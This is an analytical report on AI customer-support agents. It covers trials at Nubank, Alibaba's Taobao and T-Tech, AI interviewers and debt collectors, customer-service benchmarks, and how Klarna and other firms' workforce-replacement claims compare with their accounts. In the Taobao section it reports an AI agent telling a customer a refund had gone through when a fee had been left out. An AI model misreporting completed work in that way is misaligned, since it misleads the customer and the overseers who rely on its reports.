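*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, responds when someone asks where a new card is. At every turn, the language model receives instructions on tone and rules, a list of tools, some stock replies to adapt, notes on what it has found so far, and a routine, which is the bank's standard procedure rewritten as ordered steps. For a missing card, the routine is to greet the customer, fetch the tracking data, compare it with the expected delivery date, ask questions that depend on the type of address, and offer a new card if nothing else works.

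The model can't change Nubank's records directly. It requests one of a few functions, such as checking a delivery or reissuing a card, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model then uses the result to call another function, reply or ask a question. Because a model may repeat a request after an error, the bank's engineers built the functions so that a repeated request doesn't send a second card. The AI agent is allowed to tell the customer that something is done only after the software has confirmed it.

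Nubank's AI agent escalates when a request falls outside its routines, when it can't get the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its answer. The confidence it needs depends on the cost of a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) give a formula for this choice in *Act or Escalate?*. If the AI agent has a probability p of being right, a wrong action costs c_w and a handover costs c_l, then acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Handing over is cheaper whenever p is below 1 − c_l/c_w. If a handover costs $5 in worker time and a wrong refund costs $20, the AI agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If the mistake costs $100, the threshold rises to 95%.

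Language models don't follow this rule without help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight of them decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how reliable the evidence was. GPT-5-mini usually acted once the evidence was about 53% reliable, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Two other models mostly handed the decision over, however good the evidence was. Telling GPT-5-mini how serious mistakes were and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. None of the tasks were customer chats, and the models are well behind those of late 2026. But thresholds differed widely even between models from the same company, so a contact center that switches models can't assume the new one will escalate as often.

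### The Taobao trial

Alibaba gave the AI agent to 302 of 647 support workers, chosen by ID number, from August 15 to 31, 2024. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. Wang and colleagues, the Alibaba team, compared how each group's results changed from the first two weeks of August. Their records cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were suitable for the AI agent. Alibaba labeled suitable chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare those the AI agent took with those that went straight to a worker. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

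| Outcome | All chats | Chats suitable for AI | Chats left to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chats | 680,676 | 39,432 | 641,244 |
| Length of chat | −3.1% | −15.5% | −1.8% |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | +0.06* | −0.41 | +0.09 |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +0.3 points* | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* |

The AI agent considerably shortened the chats it handled, but customers liked them less. The 0.41-point drop in ratings is large relative to the average of 3.57, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute the drop to anything other than the AI agent and how workers supervised it.

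Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent made little difference to whether problems were solved, but this is less certain for the suitable chats. When they analyzed the data by the hour instead of by the day, repeat contacts in these chats rose by a statistically significant 2.5 points, so a small rise seems more likely than none.

### Takeovers after a technical failure and after anger

The AI agent finished 35% of its chats without help, and workers took over the rest for different reasons. Alibaba used one program to detect requests the AI agent could not handle, for example because the customer had changed the subject, and another to detect frustration in the customer's messages. Workers could also step in unprompted.

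Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the AI agent's chats with similar ones that a worker had handled alone. Both chats in a pair involved the same type of problem, an equally annoyed first message and workers with similar records. The table shows the differences in outcome.

| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
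| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.86 | −0.6 points* |
| Software flagged a request beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +21% | −0.01* | +0.4 points* |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points* |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

The percentages for chat length here differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who treated changes in the logarithm of length as percentages. For example, they report a 64.6% reduction for chats that the AI agent finished alone, but the correct figure is 48%.

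When the AI agent couldn't handle a request, a worker usually took over and resolved it. In one example, a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through. When the customer objected, a worker stepped in, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the fee. These chats took about a fifth longer than chats a worker handled from the start, but customers rated them just as highly.

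Takeovers did much less good when the software had flagged the customer as upset. Ratings fell by almost a full point, and more customers came back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues give two connected reasons, that workers stepped in late and that they put in less effort. The software tended to flag anger toward the end of a chat, when the customer's tone had already worsened. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical takeovers. A language model that rated the chats judged workers to have taken the initiative in 44% of these cases, compared with 57% of the technical ones, though workers were just as sympathetic.

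The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up because effort seems pointless. One of them, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, told the Tuck School of Business that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. Pay may also have played a part. Workers earned a fee multiplied by a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but their pay for chats suitable for AI depended only on the number of chats, so they had little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming someone down.

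The loss in the angry chats is probably overstated because the researchers picked these chats for having an upset customer, while the paired chats only had to begin in the same way. Some of these customers would have become angry with anybody. Late intervention is a more convincing explanation for the loss than the differences in effort, which are modest, at about one message in ten. The chats in which workers stepped in unprompted support this explanation, since those takeovers came early and repeat contacts fell slightly, though workers may have chosen chats they thought they could save.

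Anger also accounts for only part of the fall in ratings. Weighted by the number of chats, about two thirds of the fall came from chats that the AI agent finished alone. These chats were presumably the easy ones, and their customers came back no more often than others, but they gave ratings 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the AI agent communicates.

### More attention for the remaining chats

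Workers' own chats improved when an AI agent took over part of their load. Workers with the agent had as many chats open as workers without it, but the agent handled some of them. These workers spent about 6 fewer seconds, out of roughly 200, away from each chat they handled themselves, and they switched to another chat slightly less often. Customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher.

This effect is small per chat but applies to 94% of chats. When each change in length is multiplied by its share of chats, the AI agent's chats account for a saving of about 0.9% and the workers' chats for about 1.7%. Nearly two thirds of the time saved came from chats handled without the AI agent.

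Alibaba could have done without far fewer workers than public discussion of AI agents suggests. Its AI agent finished about a third of 5.8% of chats, or about 2% of the total. At that rate, a center with 200 workers could do without about four of them, before counting the time spent supervising the agent and handling the longer chats that workers take over from it.

Companies could also assign a few people to supervise AI agents full time. Specialists might spot trouble sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists would spend their days with customers the software had already annoyed and would gradually lose touch with ordinary problems. Lu suggests offering them extra training, incentives and recognition. By using specialists, companies would also lose the better service in the chats that workers keep.

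### AI that conducts job interviews

Talking on the phone is harder for software than typing, and two large trials of AI callers had opposite results. In one, AI agents interviewed applicants for customer service jobs. The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level postings in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, to an AI agent, or to a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview, together with a standardized test, and decided whom to hire. The main results compare applications assigned to a human recruiter with those assigned to the AI agent, 53,660 in total.

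With AI interviews instead of human ones, the share of applicants who received job offers rose by 12%, the share who started work by 18%, and the share still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results. Because starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same percentage, people hired after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those hired after a human one.

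Jabarian and Henkel treat the AI agent as a way of collecting information. Its success is consistent with that view, since its job was to ask relevant questions and record the answers, while a person made the hiring decision. Applicants also had good reason to cooperate. Nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI agent, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason. The article also reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, which used up some of the time saved.

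### AI that collects debts

The other trial tested whether software could persuade people to do something they didn't want to do. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that phones borrowers who miss a payment. The lender's AI caller, in use since 2018, was closer to a phone menu than a modern AI agent. It had a plainly synthetic voice, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script.

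Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger new cases involving borrowers who had fallen behind before. Half went to human callers from the start. The AI caller phoned the other half on days 2 to 5 after the missed payment, and human callers took over on day 6. Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue amount, giving less weight to money paid later.

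After the first day of calls, the AI caller had collected 9 percentage points less than human callers, and by day 5 the gap was 12 points. People took over after four days of AI calls, and the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. It then barely changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

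The lender left debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to the AI caller permanently. Borrowers just below and just above that limit should be nearly identical, so Choi and colleagues compared the two groups, an approach called regression discontinuity. The AI caller was 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

Part of the gap came from differences in how the callers worked. Human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often on the first day, and for part of the period they were quicker to call borrowers' relatives and colleagues. But the gap was still about 9 points after the lender stopped all such calls before day 5, and the time between calls explained less than 2 points of the gap on the first day.

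Promises seem to matter more. On the first call a borrower answered, the AI caller obtained a promise to pay 21 percentage points less often than human callers did. Borrowers who promised the AI were also 20 percentage points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a person. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to software. Another possible explanation is that the AI was bad at the job, because it had a robotic voice, followed a script and couldn't respond flexibly to excuses. Its answered calls were about 31 seconds shorter after adjusting for time of day. The trial can't separate these explanations, because no human caller was as ineffective as the AI. Weekend calls and inexperienced callers also collected less at first, but that difference disappeared within days.

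Better AI callers would be more skilled, but customers may still feel less obligation to an AI than to a person. An earlier sales experiment that Choi and colleagues cite found that AI callers were as effective as proficient salespeople when they did not disclose that they were AI. When they disclosed it at the start of the call, their success rate fell by 80%. If customers respond the same way to modern AI voices, companies that disclose their use of AI will benefit less from it in calls that depend on persuasion.

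### What AI agents could do by 2026

Nubank tested its AI agents on real customers, starting each new version with 1% of contacts and comparing it with the version already in use. The table lists the five that Gupta and colleagues report. The last column shows the change in the share of customers who finished without a support worker. All figures are in percentage points.

| AI agent's subject | Net promoter score compared with human experts | Change in net promoter score | Change in share finished without a worker |
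|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product questions | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

Four of the five came within about 10 points of human experts. The exception talks to people about overdue loans, which is consistent with the debt-collection results. The comparison probably favors the software, since people get the cases it transfers. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work at Nubank, acknowledge that a company can raise its AI agent's score by transferring difficult customers sooner. The share of cases finished without a worker, like containment, may include customers who gave up.

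The gain in card delivery was so large partly because the old AI agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer. Over ten versions, Nubank's engineers added the routine, the tracking data, earlier escalation of frustrated customers and the ability to reissue a card. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 also improved the results, though the new model did not look up the customer's data before answering until it was explicitly instructed to.

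*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach to escalation at the technology company T-Tech. The company's software learned from records of what support workers clicked and typed. It then proposed each step to workers, who accepted or corrected it, and a second model learned from their responses to predict which proposals they would accept. In the final stage, the software carries out the steps that score above a set threshold and passes the uncertain ones to a worker. It continues once the worker has completed the step.

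In a randomized test with about 15,000 customers in each group, the time workers spent per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, or 39%. Workers who graded the results without knowing their origin found no difference in correctness. An earlier version, in which workers still approved the important steps, saved 16% compared with an ordinary chatbot plus scripted steps. The software completed 45% of sessions alone, but that figure includes customers who stopped replying, some of whom had presumably given up, and a later message from the same person counted as a new session.

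Workers accepted about 87% of the software's proposed clicks but only 51% of its proposed messages. More than a third of the rejections reflected the worker's own preferences or optional steps, so the 51% acceptance rate understates the quality of the messages. The system ran on a small 7-billion-parameter model, far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so much of its success came from the training records and the rules for handing over.

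### Scores on customer service benchmarks

Results vary by company, so developers also use a common test called τ-bench ("tau-bench"). A program plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a product, and the AI agent must follow the company's policy and use its tools. The test checks whether the records end up correct. By 2026, leading models regularly exceeded 80% on the airline, shopping and telecom tasks, according to *τ-knowledge* (2026) from Sierra, which developed the benchmark and sells AI agents for customer service. The airline scores deserve some caution because *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University page, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys.

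*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version set in a bank. The AI agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents, and a typical task draws on 19 of them and takes nine or ten actions. In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks on the first try. A later model reached 37.4%. By December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, and two other models scored just over 50%. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with Sierra's, but the best result roughly doubled in nine months. Sierra gives no score for human workers, who might also struggle with 700 documents.

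Sierra also reports how often a model completes the same task four times in a row. For the model that scored 37.4%, the figure was 20.6%. If the model were equally likely to succeed on every task, the figure would be only about 2% (0.374⁴). The model must therefore be reliable on some tasks and fail almost every time on others. Companies that can identify the second group in advance can send those tasks to people.

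Speech remained harder than text in early 2026. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested text and voice agents on the same 278 tasks. GPT-5 completed 85% in writing, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. These results are already out of date. *DuplexWorld*, a voice benchmark from August 2026, describes current voice agents as far more capable than those Ray and colleagues tested.

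### Limits of the model and limits of the handover

Newer evidence helps separate the causes of Taobao's problems in 2024. The 44% of chats that went beyond the AI agent's abilities mostly reflected limits of the model and its tools. In the refund example, the AI agent repeated that the money had been sent, while the worker went back to the order. Sierra found that the strongest models now search again whenever a customer adds something new, while weaker ones rely on what they found at the start. The low ratings for chats that the AI agent finished alone also look like a limit of the 2024 software, since Nubank's customers now give its AI agents ratings close to those of human experts.

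Human agents took over late because of how Alibaba designed the system. The software flagged customers only after they had become upset, then passed the chat to an agent who had about three chats open and got no bonus for handling it well. A better model would make fewer customers angry, but with the same design, those who did get angry would still be served badly.

Detecting frustration earlier is also difficult. At NatWest, Atreya and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's ratings of conversations with those of human specialists. The ratings matched 79–92% of the time on matters such as accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, where random yes-or-no guesses could match half the time. T-Tech's method largely avoids the problem because the software hands over to a worker when it is unsure, before the customer has seen a bad reply. The worker then only has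 to settle one step, without having to calm an argument.

A better model or an earlier handover might not have reduced Taobao's repeat contacts, because the AI agent could offer only the same fixed remedies as the workers.

Lu said that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely", citing Klarna's partial return to human staff and the Taobao trial. But a company can need far fewer people without automating everything. If T-Tech's saving of 39% held for all the contacts of a center with 200 workers, the center would need about 122, and a person would still make every decision that the software was unsure about.

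## Company replacement programs and partial reversals, 2024–2026

T-Tech measured its 39% saving in a randomized test, but most companies publish no test. They announce how many people their AI agent can replace, and some later announce that they are hiring again. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. Klarna went public in 2025, so readers can compare its claims with its accounts.

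### Klarna's first month

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI agent, built on OpenAI's models, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time support workers in its press release, which FF News reprinted as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. The company reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with a person, and that repeat contacts fell by 25%. It expected the software to add $40 million to its profit that year.

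OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting the project, lists the same seven claims in the same words. News outlets were still repeating the claims in late 2025, but this doesn't confirm them, because they all came from Klarna.

Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained two of the figures in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024). Klarna bought all its customer support from outsourcers, and it now needed a little over 2,000 of their workers instead of the usual 3,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those outsourcers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them.

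The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) pointed out that Klarna had laid off about as many people in 2022 as the AI agent was supposed to replace. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of those people were support workers and that the AI agent would not lead to layoffs at Klarna. Even if both statements are true, people could still lose work, because any job losses would be at Klarna's outsourcers.

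### How many workers 2.3 million chats would need

The company calculates "equivalent workers" by multiplying the number of contacts by the minutes a support worker would have spent on each, then dividing by the minutes a worker has for contacts in a month. A worker paid for 160 hours a month who spends 80% of them on contacts has 128 hours, or 7,680 minutes.

At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 422,000 hours, or about 600 hours a month for each of 700 workers. That is nearly five times the hours one person has available. The workers could have done this only by handling several chats at once, unless the 11 minutes measure something other than labor.

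| Assumption about the 2.3 million chats | Labor per chat | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes, one chat at a time | 11 minutes | 3,300 |
| 11 minutes, 2.7 chats at once, as on Taobao | 4.1 minutes | 1,220 |
| Whatever makes Klarna's figure come out | 2.3 minutes | 700 |

If the 11 minutes in the first row were labor time, the AI agent would have done more work than all 3,000 of Klarna's outsourced workers had, so the figure must measure something else. It may run from the customer's first message to the solution, including the wait for a free worker. In that case, much of the drop from 11 minutes to 2 came from eliminating the wait, which helps customers but saves no labor.

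This check does not show that Klarna inflated the 700 figure, since using 11 minutes per chat would have produced a much larger one. But a chat that takes a support worker only 2.3 minutes is very simple, such as a question about when a payment is due. Some of the chats may not have replaced any labor, because a customer who would never have waited for a person may ask software a question at midnight.

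Siemiatkowski's own figures also suggest that the AI agent took the easy chats. It handled two thirds of the chats, but Klarna needed only 700 fewer workers out of 3,000, or 23%. Some of the 3,000 probably answered phones and email, which would explain part of the gap.

The meaning of "handled" is also unclear. Klarna announced the number of conversations the AI agent had, not the number of problems it solved. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tried it in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. He called it "basically a filter" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). If Klarna counted chats like his, some of the 2.3 million conversations also took up a worker's time.

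The 25% drop in repeat contacts is the strongest sign that the software solved problems, but Klarna did not publish how it made the comparison. If it compared the AI agent's chats with those left to workers, the drop could be entirely due to the AI agent handling easier chats. In Alibaba's randomized trial six months later, an AI agent did not reduce repeat contacts.

### Why 30% of contacts can be 15% of the work

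Software vendors often advertise the share of contacts that their product handles. The effect on staffing can be estimated for the center with 12,000 contacts a day, an average handle time of 6 minutes and 200 workers. Suppose an AI agent takes 30% of the contacts, all short ones that workers used to finish in 3 minutes.

- The AI agent takes 3,600 contacts, which is 3,600 × 3 = 10,800 minutes of work.
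- The center had 72,000 minutes of work a day, so this is 15% of it, or 30 workers out of 200.
- The other 8,400 contacts still need 61,200 minutes, or 7.3 minutes each.

A manager who expected 30% fewer staff would be short of 30 people, and might blame the remaining workers for their longer calls.

The saving is smaller still if the 30% measures containment, which also counts customers who gave up. Suppose a quarter of the 3,600 come back to a support worker, and each takes 4 minutes because the customer also has to explain the failed attempt. These 900 contacts add 3,600 minutes, which reduces the net saving to 7,200 minutes, or 10% of the work. A company claiming "30% automated" would then be saving the work of 20 workers.

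To judge such a claim, a reader therefore needs to know how long the automated contacts used to take and how many of those customers contacted the company again. Few companies publish either number. A rise in the remaining workers' handle time is a useful substitute because it suggests that the software took over the short contacts.

### The return to hiring people

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. He said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Three months earlier, he had told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job people do.

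According to Ivanova, Klarna had taken on only two freelance support workers, in a pilot that let them choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. A spokesperson said Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, with these freelancers as the only exception, and was "very much still AI-first".

Klarna had already promised customers access to a human in its February 2024 press release. It later wanted some conversations to go to its own freelancers instead of an outsourcer.

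Siemiatkowski denied this was a retreat. Within about a week of the first headlines, he said the AI agent was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, work that about 800 people used to do, and that Klarna was giving it more to do (OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* summarizes the interview). The new hires would take the more demanding conversations. At launch, for instance, the AI agent could not tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service.

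The evidence supports Klarna's chief executive on the main point. Bringing in two freelancers did not reverse a program that had replaced the work of hundreds of people, and nobody has reported that Klarna switched off the AI agent or narrowed its tasks. His remark about quality still deserves some weight, because he was preparing to sell shares and had little reason to admit a fault that did not exist.

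Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs, and that customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, Klarna had said that satisfaction did not drop after it introduced the AI agent. Both may be right, because if most questions are simple, average satisfaction can hold steady while customers with the hardest problems get worse service.

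### From 700 workers to 853

The May 2025 figures imply about twice as much labor per contact as the first month's. Spreading 1.3 million errands over 800 workers gives 1,625 each a month, or 4.7 minutes of work per errand, compared with the 2.3 minutes implied by the original claim. The later figure is more believable because it would fit an 11-minute chat if each worker handled about 2.3 chats at once.

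Klarna had switched from counting conversations to counting errands, and one errand may take several conversations. The count of contacts therefore fell by more than 40% while the count of equivalent workers rose by about 100, and there is no way to tell from the two figures whether the AI agent was doing more or less work.

A Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive in May 2025 that the AI agent handled two thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. These look like the first month's results restated 15 months later, since the drop from 11 minutes to 2 reported for that month is also 82%.

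In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna's AI agent was doing the work of 853 employees and raised the estimated savings to $60 million. Customer Experience Dive describes 853 as a rise from 700 at the start of that year, but Klarna had already claimed more than 800 for 2024 in its share sale filing. The increase over the year was therefore at most 7%, while active customers grew by 32%. Either new customers needed less help or the AI agent's share of the work was no longer growing.

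The $60 million is harder to interpret because Siemiatkowski, as reported, did not specify the period it covers. If it is a yearly saving, it equals about $70,000 per equivalent worker, compared with $49,000 in 2024. If it is the total since launch, the company was saving at a lower rate in 2025 than in 2024.

### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna's accounts combine customer service and operations in a single figure, which is broader than support alone but the closest available check on the claimed savings. Fintech Takes (2025) reports the annual figures from the share-sale filing, and the quarterly figures come from Klarna's published results (Klarna, 2025; Klarna, 2026).

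| Period | Cost of customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million | +14% |

Klarna's costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the AI agent existed, and by $37 million in 2024. The filing credits the AI agent with saving $39 million in 2024, almost exactly the forecast of $40 million. If that is right, costs would not have fallen in 2024 without the AI agent. Growth in purchases could explain this, but nobody outside Klarna can check.

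The AI agent saved $39 million, or 16% of the $242 million that customer service and operations would have cost without it. That is a substantial saving, though well short of two thirds. Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, called the savings measly next to total expenses of $2.9 billion, but the cost of customer service and operations is a fairer comparison.

Klarna's customer service costs have since risen again. The increase is consistent with the savings Klarna claims, because the company measures them against what it would otherwise have spent, and its business has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, service costs rose by 14%, while the number of customers rose by 8%, the value of purchases by 18% and revenue by 27%. Service therefore became about 5% more expensive per customer but about 4% cheaper per dollar of purchases, so a company can choose the comparison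 that looks better.

Klarna's press release for that quarter does not mention equivalent workers. Its 2026 announcements instead emphasize revenue per employee, which reached $1.24 million at the end of 2025, according to its fourth-quarter results (2026), and nearly $1.4 million in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, revenue growth had slowed to 12%, Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports. Klarna had warned in the summer that an accounting change for some loans would lower reported revenue from July onward, so revenue per employee is not quite comparable before and after the change.

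Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of support work. Klarna's own staff fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to Banking Dive (2025), and to about 2,907 by November 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* (2025). Klarna attributed much of the decline to AI and achieved it mostly by not replacing people who left. But outsourcers employed its support workers, so these totals never included them. The 2,600 lost positions therefore do not include the 700 equivalent workers, although news reports often present the two numbers together as though one explained the other.

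### Salesforce and Microsoft

Salesforce, an American company that sells customer management software, reduced its support workforce from 9,000 to about 5,000, chief executive Marc Benioff said in an interview published around the start of September 2025. He said the company needed fewer people to work alongside its AI agents. Salesforce then explained that it had stopped filling vacant support jobs and had moved hundreds of employees to sales and other departments.

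That explanation accounts for only part of the 4,000. If 30% of the workers left each year and Salesforce replaced none of them, shrinking from 9,000 to 5,000 would take about 20 months, but Salesforce had been selling its AI agents for less than a year. The rest must have come from layoffs, transfers, unusually high turnover, or counting from an earlier peak. Benioff also had a reason to present the cut as a success for AI, because Salesforce sells the same software to other companies' contact centers and uses itself as the example.

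In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had told employees that AI saved more than $500 million in the company's call centers over the previous year. Microsoft had announced about 9,000 layoffs a week earlier, and many reports connected the two. But the layoffs were company-wide, and Althoff's reported remarks did not include a figure for support workers.

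At the American median wage of $21.53 an hour, $500 million would pay about 11,000 support workers for a year. If Microsoft had dismissed that many, outsiders would probably have noticed. The saving may have come from smaller contracts with outsourcers, shorter calls or inquiries that no longer reached a person. Only some of these reduce jobs.

### Commonwealth Bank takes back 45 job cuts

The clearest reversal was small, involving 45 customer service jobs at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut the jobs after introducing an AI voice agent that answered calls. In August it apologized and let the workers keep their jobs. It said the jobs were not redundant and that its assessment had not considered everything it should have.

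Australia's Finance Sector Union, which had taken the bank to the national workplace tribunal, said the bank had told staff that the AI agent had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But workers reported that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

Even the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week did not justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes 6 minutes, 2,000 calls take 200 hours. A worker on a 37.5-hour week who spends 80% of it on calls has 30 hours for them, so the saving is about seven jobs. To justify 45, each call would have had to last about 40 minutes. The AI agent might also have shortened calls that it didn't finish, but those time savings would have to account for most of the 45 jobs.

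This case became public because the workers had a union and access to a tribunal that could make the bank explain itself. When a company uses fewer workers from an outsourcer abroad, no one is as well placed to ask for the call volumes.

### Uber cuts before the software is ready

On July 22, 2026, Uber cut nearly 10% of the staff in the division that handles customer support. Prokerala's *Uber trims 10 pc of customer service staff amid AI efficiency push* (2026), a news agency report, describes this as the first time Uber had linked job cuts directly to AI. The headline of Moon's *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (2026) went further, describing the cut as "in favor of using AI".

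According to an internal memo, Uber instead reorganized its customer service division first, so that it could use AI more widely later. 凤凰网's *Uber客户服务部门裁员10%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, paraphrases the memo, which the executive in charge of the division wrote. She said the division had made some progress with AI but had become too complicated and divided, and that it could not expand the technology on top of fragmented processes. She did not claim that AI agents had already taken over a tenth of the work.

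Uber also ordered remote staff in the division to move to designated offices. Such orders usually lead some people to resign, so the division may shrink by more than 10%, and part of the decline will be unrelated to AI. An outsider would need to know Uber's contact volumes and how many contacts its AI agents finish to tell how much of the cut the software can cover.

Uber and Commonwealth Bank both acted on what they expected AI to do. The bank's expectation proved wrong within weeks. Uber's decision may well turn out better because software is much better in 2026 than it was in 2025, but Uber's announcement is not evidence that it has.

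### Who publishes these figures, and why

Company claims overrepresent successful deployments, because a company whose AI agent works well has reason to announce it, while one whose agent fails can quietly turn it off. A famous company's reversal also makes news, even if the company hires only two people. Headlines therefore make both successes and retreats look larger than they typically are.

People also make these claims for different reasons. Klarna was preparing to sell shares, and Leggett suspects it timed its cost cutting to look good to investors. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that he wanted to warn policymakers about what was coming. By the time Klarna listed in New York in September 2025, he was playing down cost savings. He said investors would not cheer the $2 million Klarna had saved by dropping Salesforce's software, because they wanted growth (The Star's *Europe's AI poster child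 Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025)).

Vendors such as Salesforce, OpenAI and Microsoft gain when customers believe that their products replace workers, while unions gain when the public believes they don't. An executive who has to cut costs anyway may prefer to cite AI as the reason, because it sounds better than falling sales. Executives also face pressure from competitors. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. According to the survey, only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return.

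Some statements are more credible because they go against the speaker's interest. Examples are Siemiatkowski's remark about lower quality, the bank's admission of error, and Siemiatkowski's explanation that the $40 million was a difference from a budget, which let others see how uncertain the figure was.

### What 275 service leaders reported

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also covers companies that never announced anything. Gartner asked 275 customer service leaders about the effects of AI and published the results in late 2026. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the main findings.

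| Answer | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Reduced the number of support workers because of AI | 21% |
| Had a hiring freeze | 45% |
| Moved support workers to other departments | 39% |
| Moved support workers to different jobs within customer service | 71% |
| Used forced reductions, such as layoffs | 20% |
| Rehired people after earlier reductions | 7% |
| Planned to rehire within 18 months | 11% |

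The 21% of companies that had reduced staff because of AI had cut an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Assuming that AI led to no reductions at the rest, the average cut across all 275 companies was 3.5%, a modest decline of a little over 2% a year.

This average gives every company the same weight. If one company with 10,000 workers cuts 30% of them and nine companies with 100 workers each cut none, the average cut is 3%, but 28% of all workers (3,000 of 10,900) lose their jobs. Large companies can afford to build better AI agents, so the share of workers affected could be well above 3.5%. The share could also be lower if small companies made the deepest cuts.

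The sample is also small. Even if it were random, the true share of companies that cut staff because of AI could be anywhere from 16% to 26%, and the share that rehired from 4% to 10%. Surveys of executives are rarely random. This one also leaves out anyone whose department no longer exists, such as the head of a contact center that closed and handed its work to an AI agent or an outsourcer. Leaders may also understate cuts in their own departments, while chief executives overstate them to investors.

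Gartner's analysts warn against a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which companies cut staff because of what they expect AI to do, then pay to recruit and train people again. Gartner had predicted that half the companies that cut support staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. If the 7% of companies in the survey that rehired were all among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of that group has rehired. But the question seems to have covered earlier reductions of any kind. It would also count a company that cut 100 people and rehired two the same as one that rehired them all, and Klarna shows how little rehiring can qualify. The prediction is therefore not yet confirmed.

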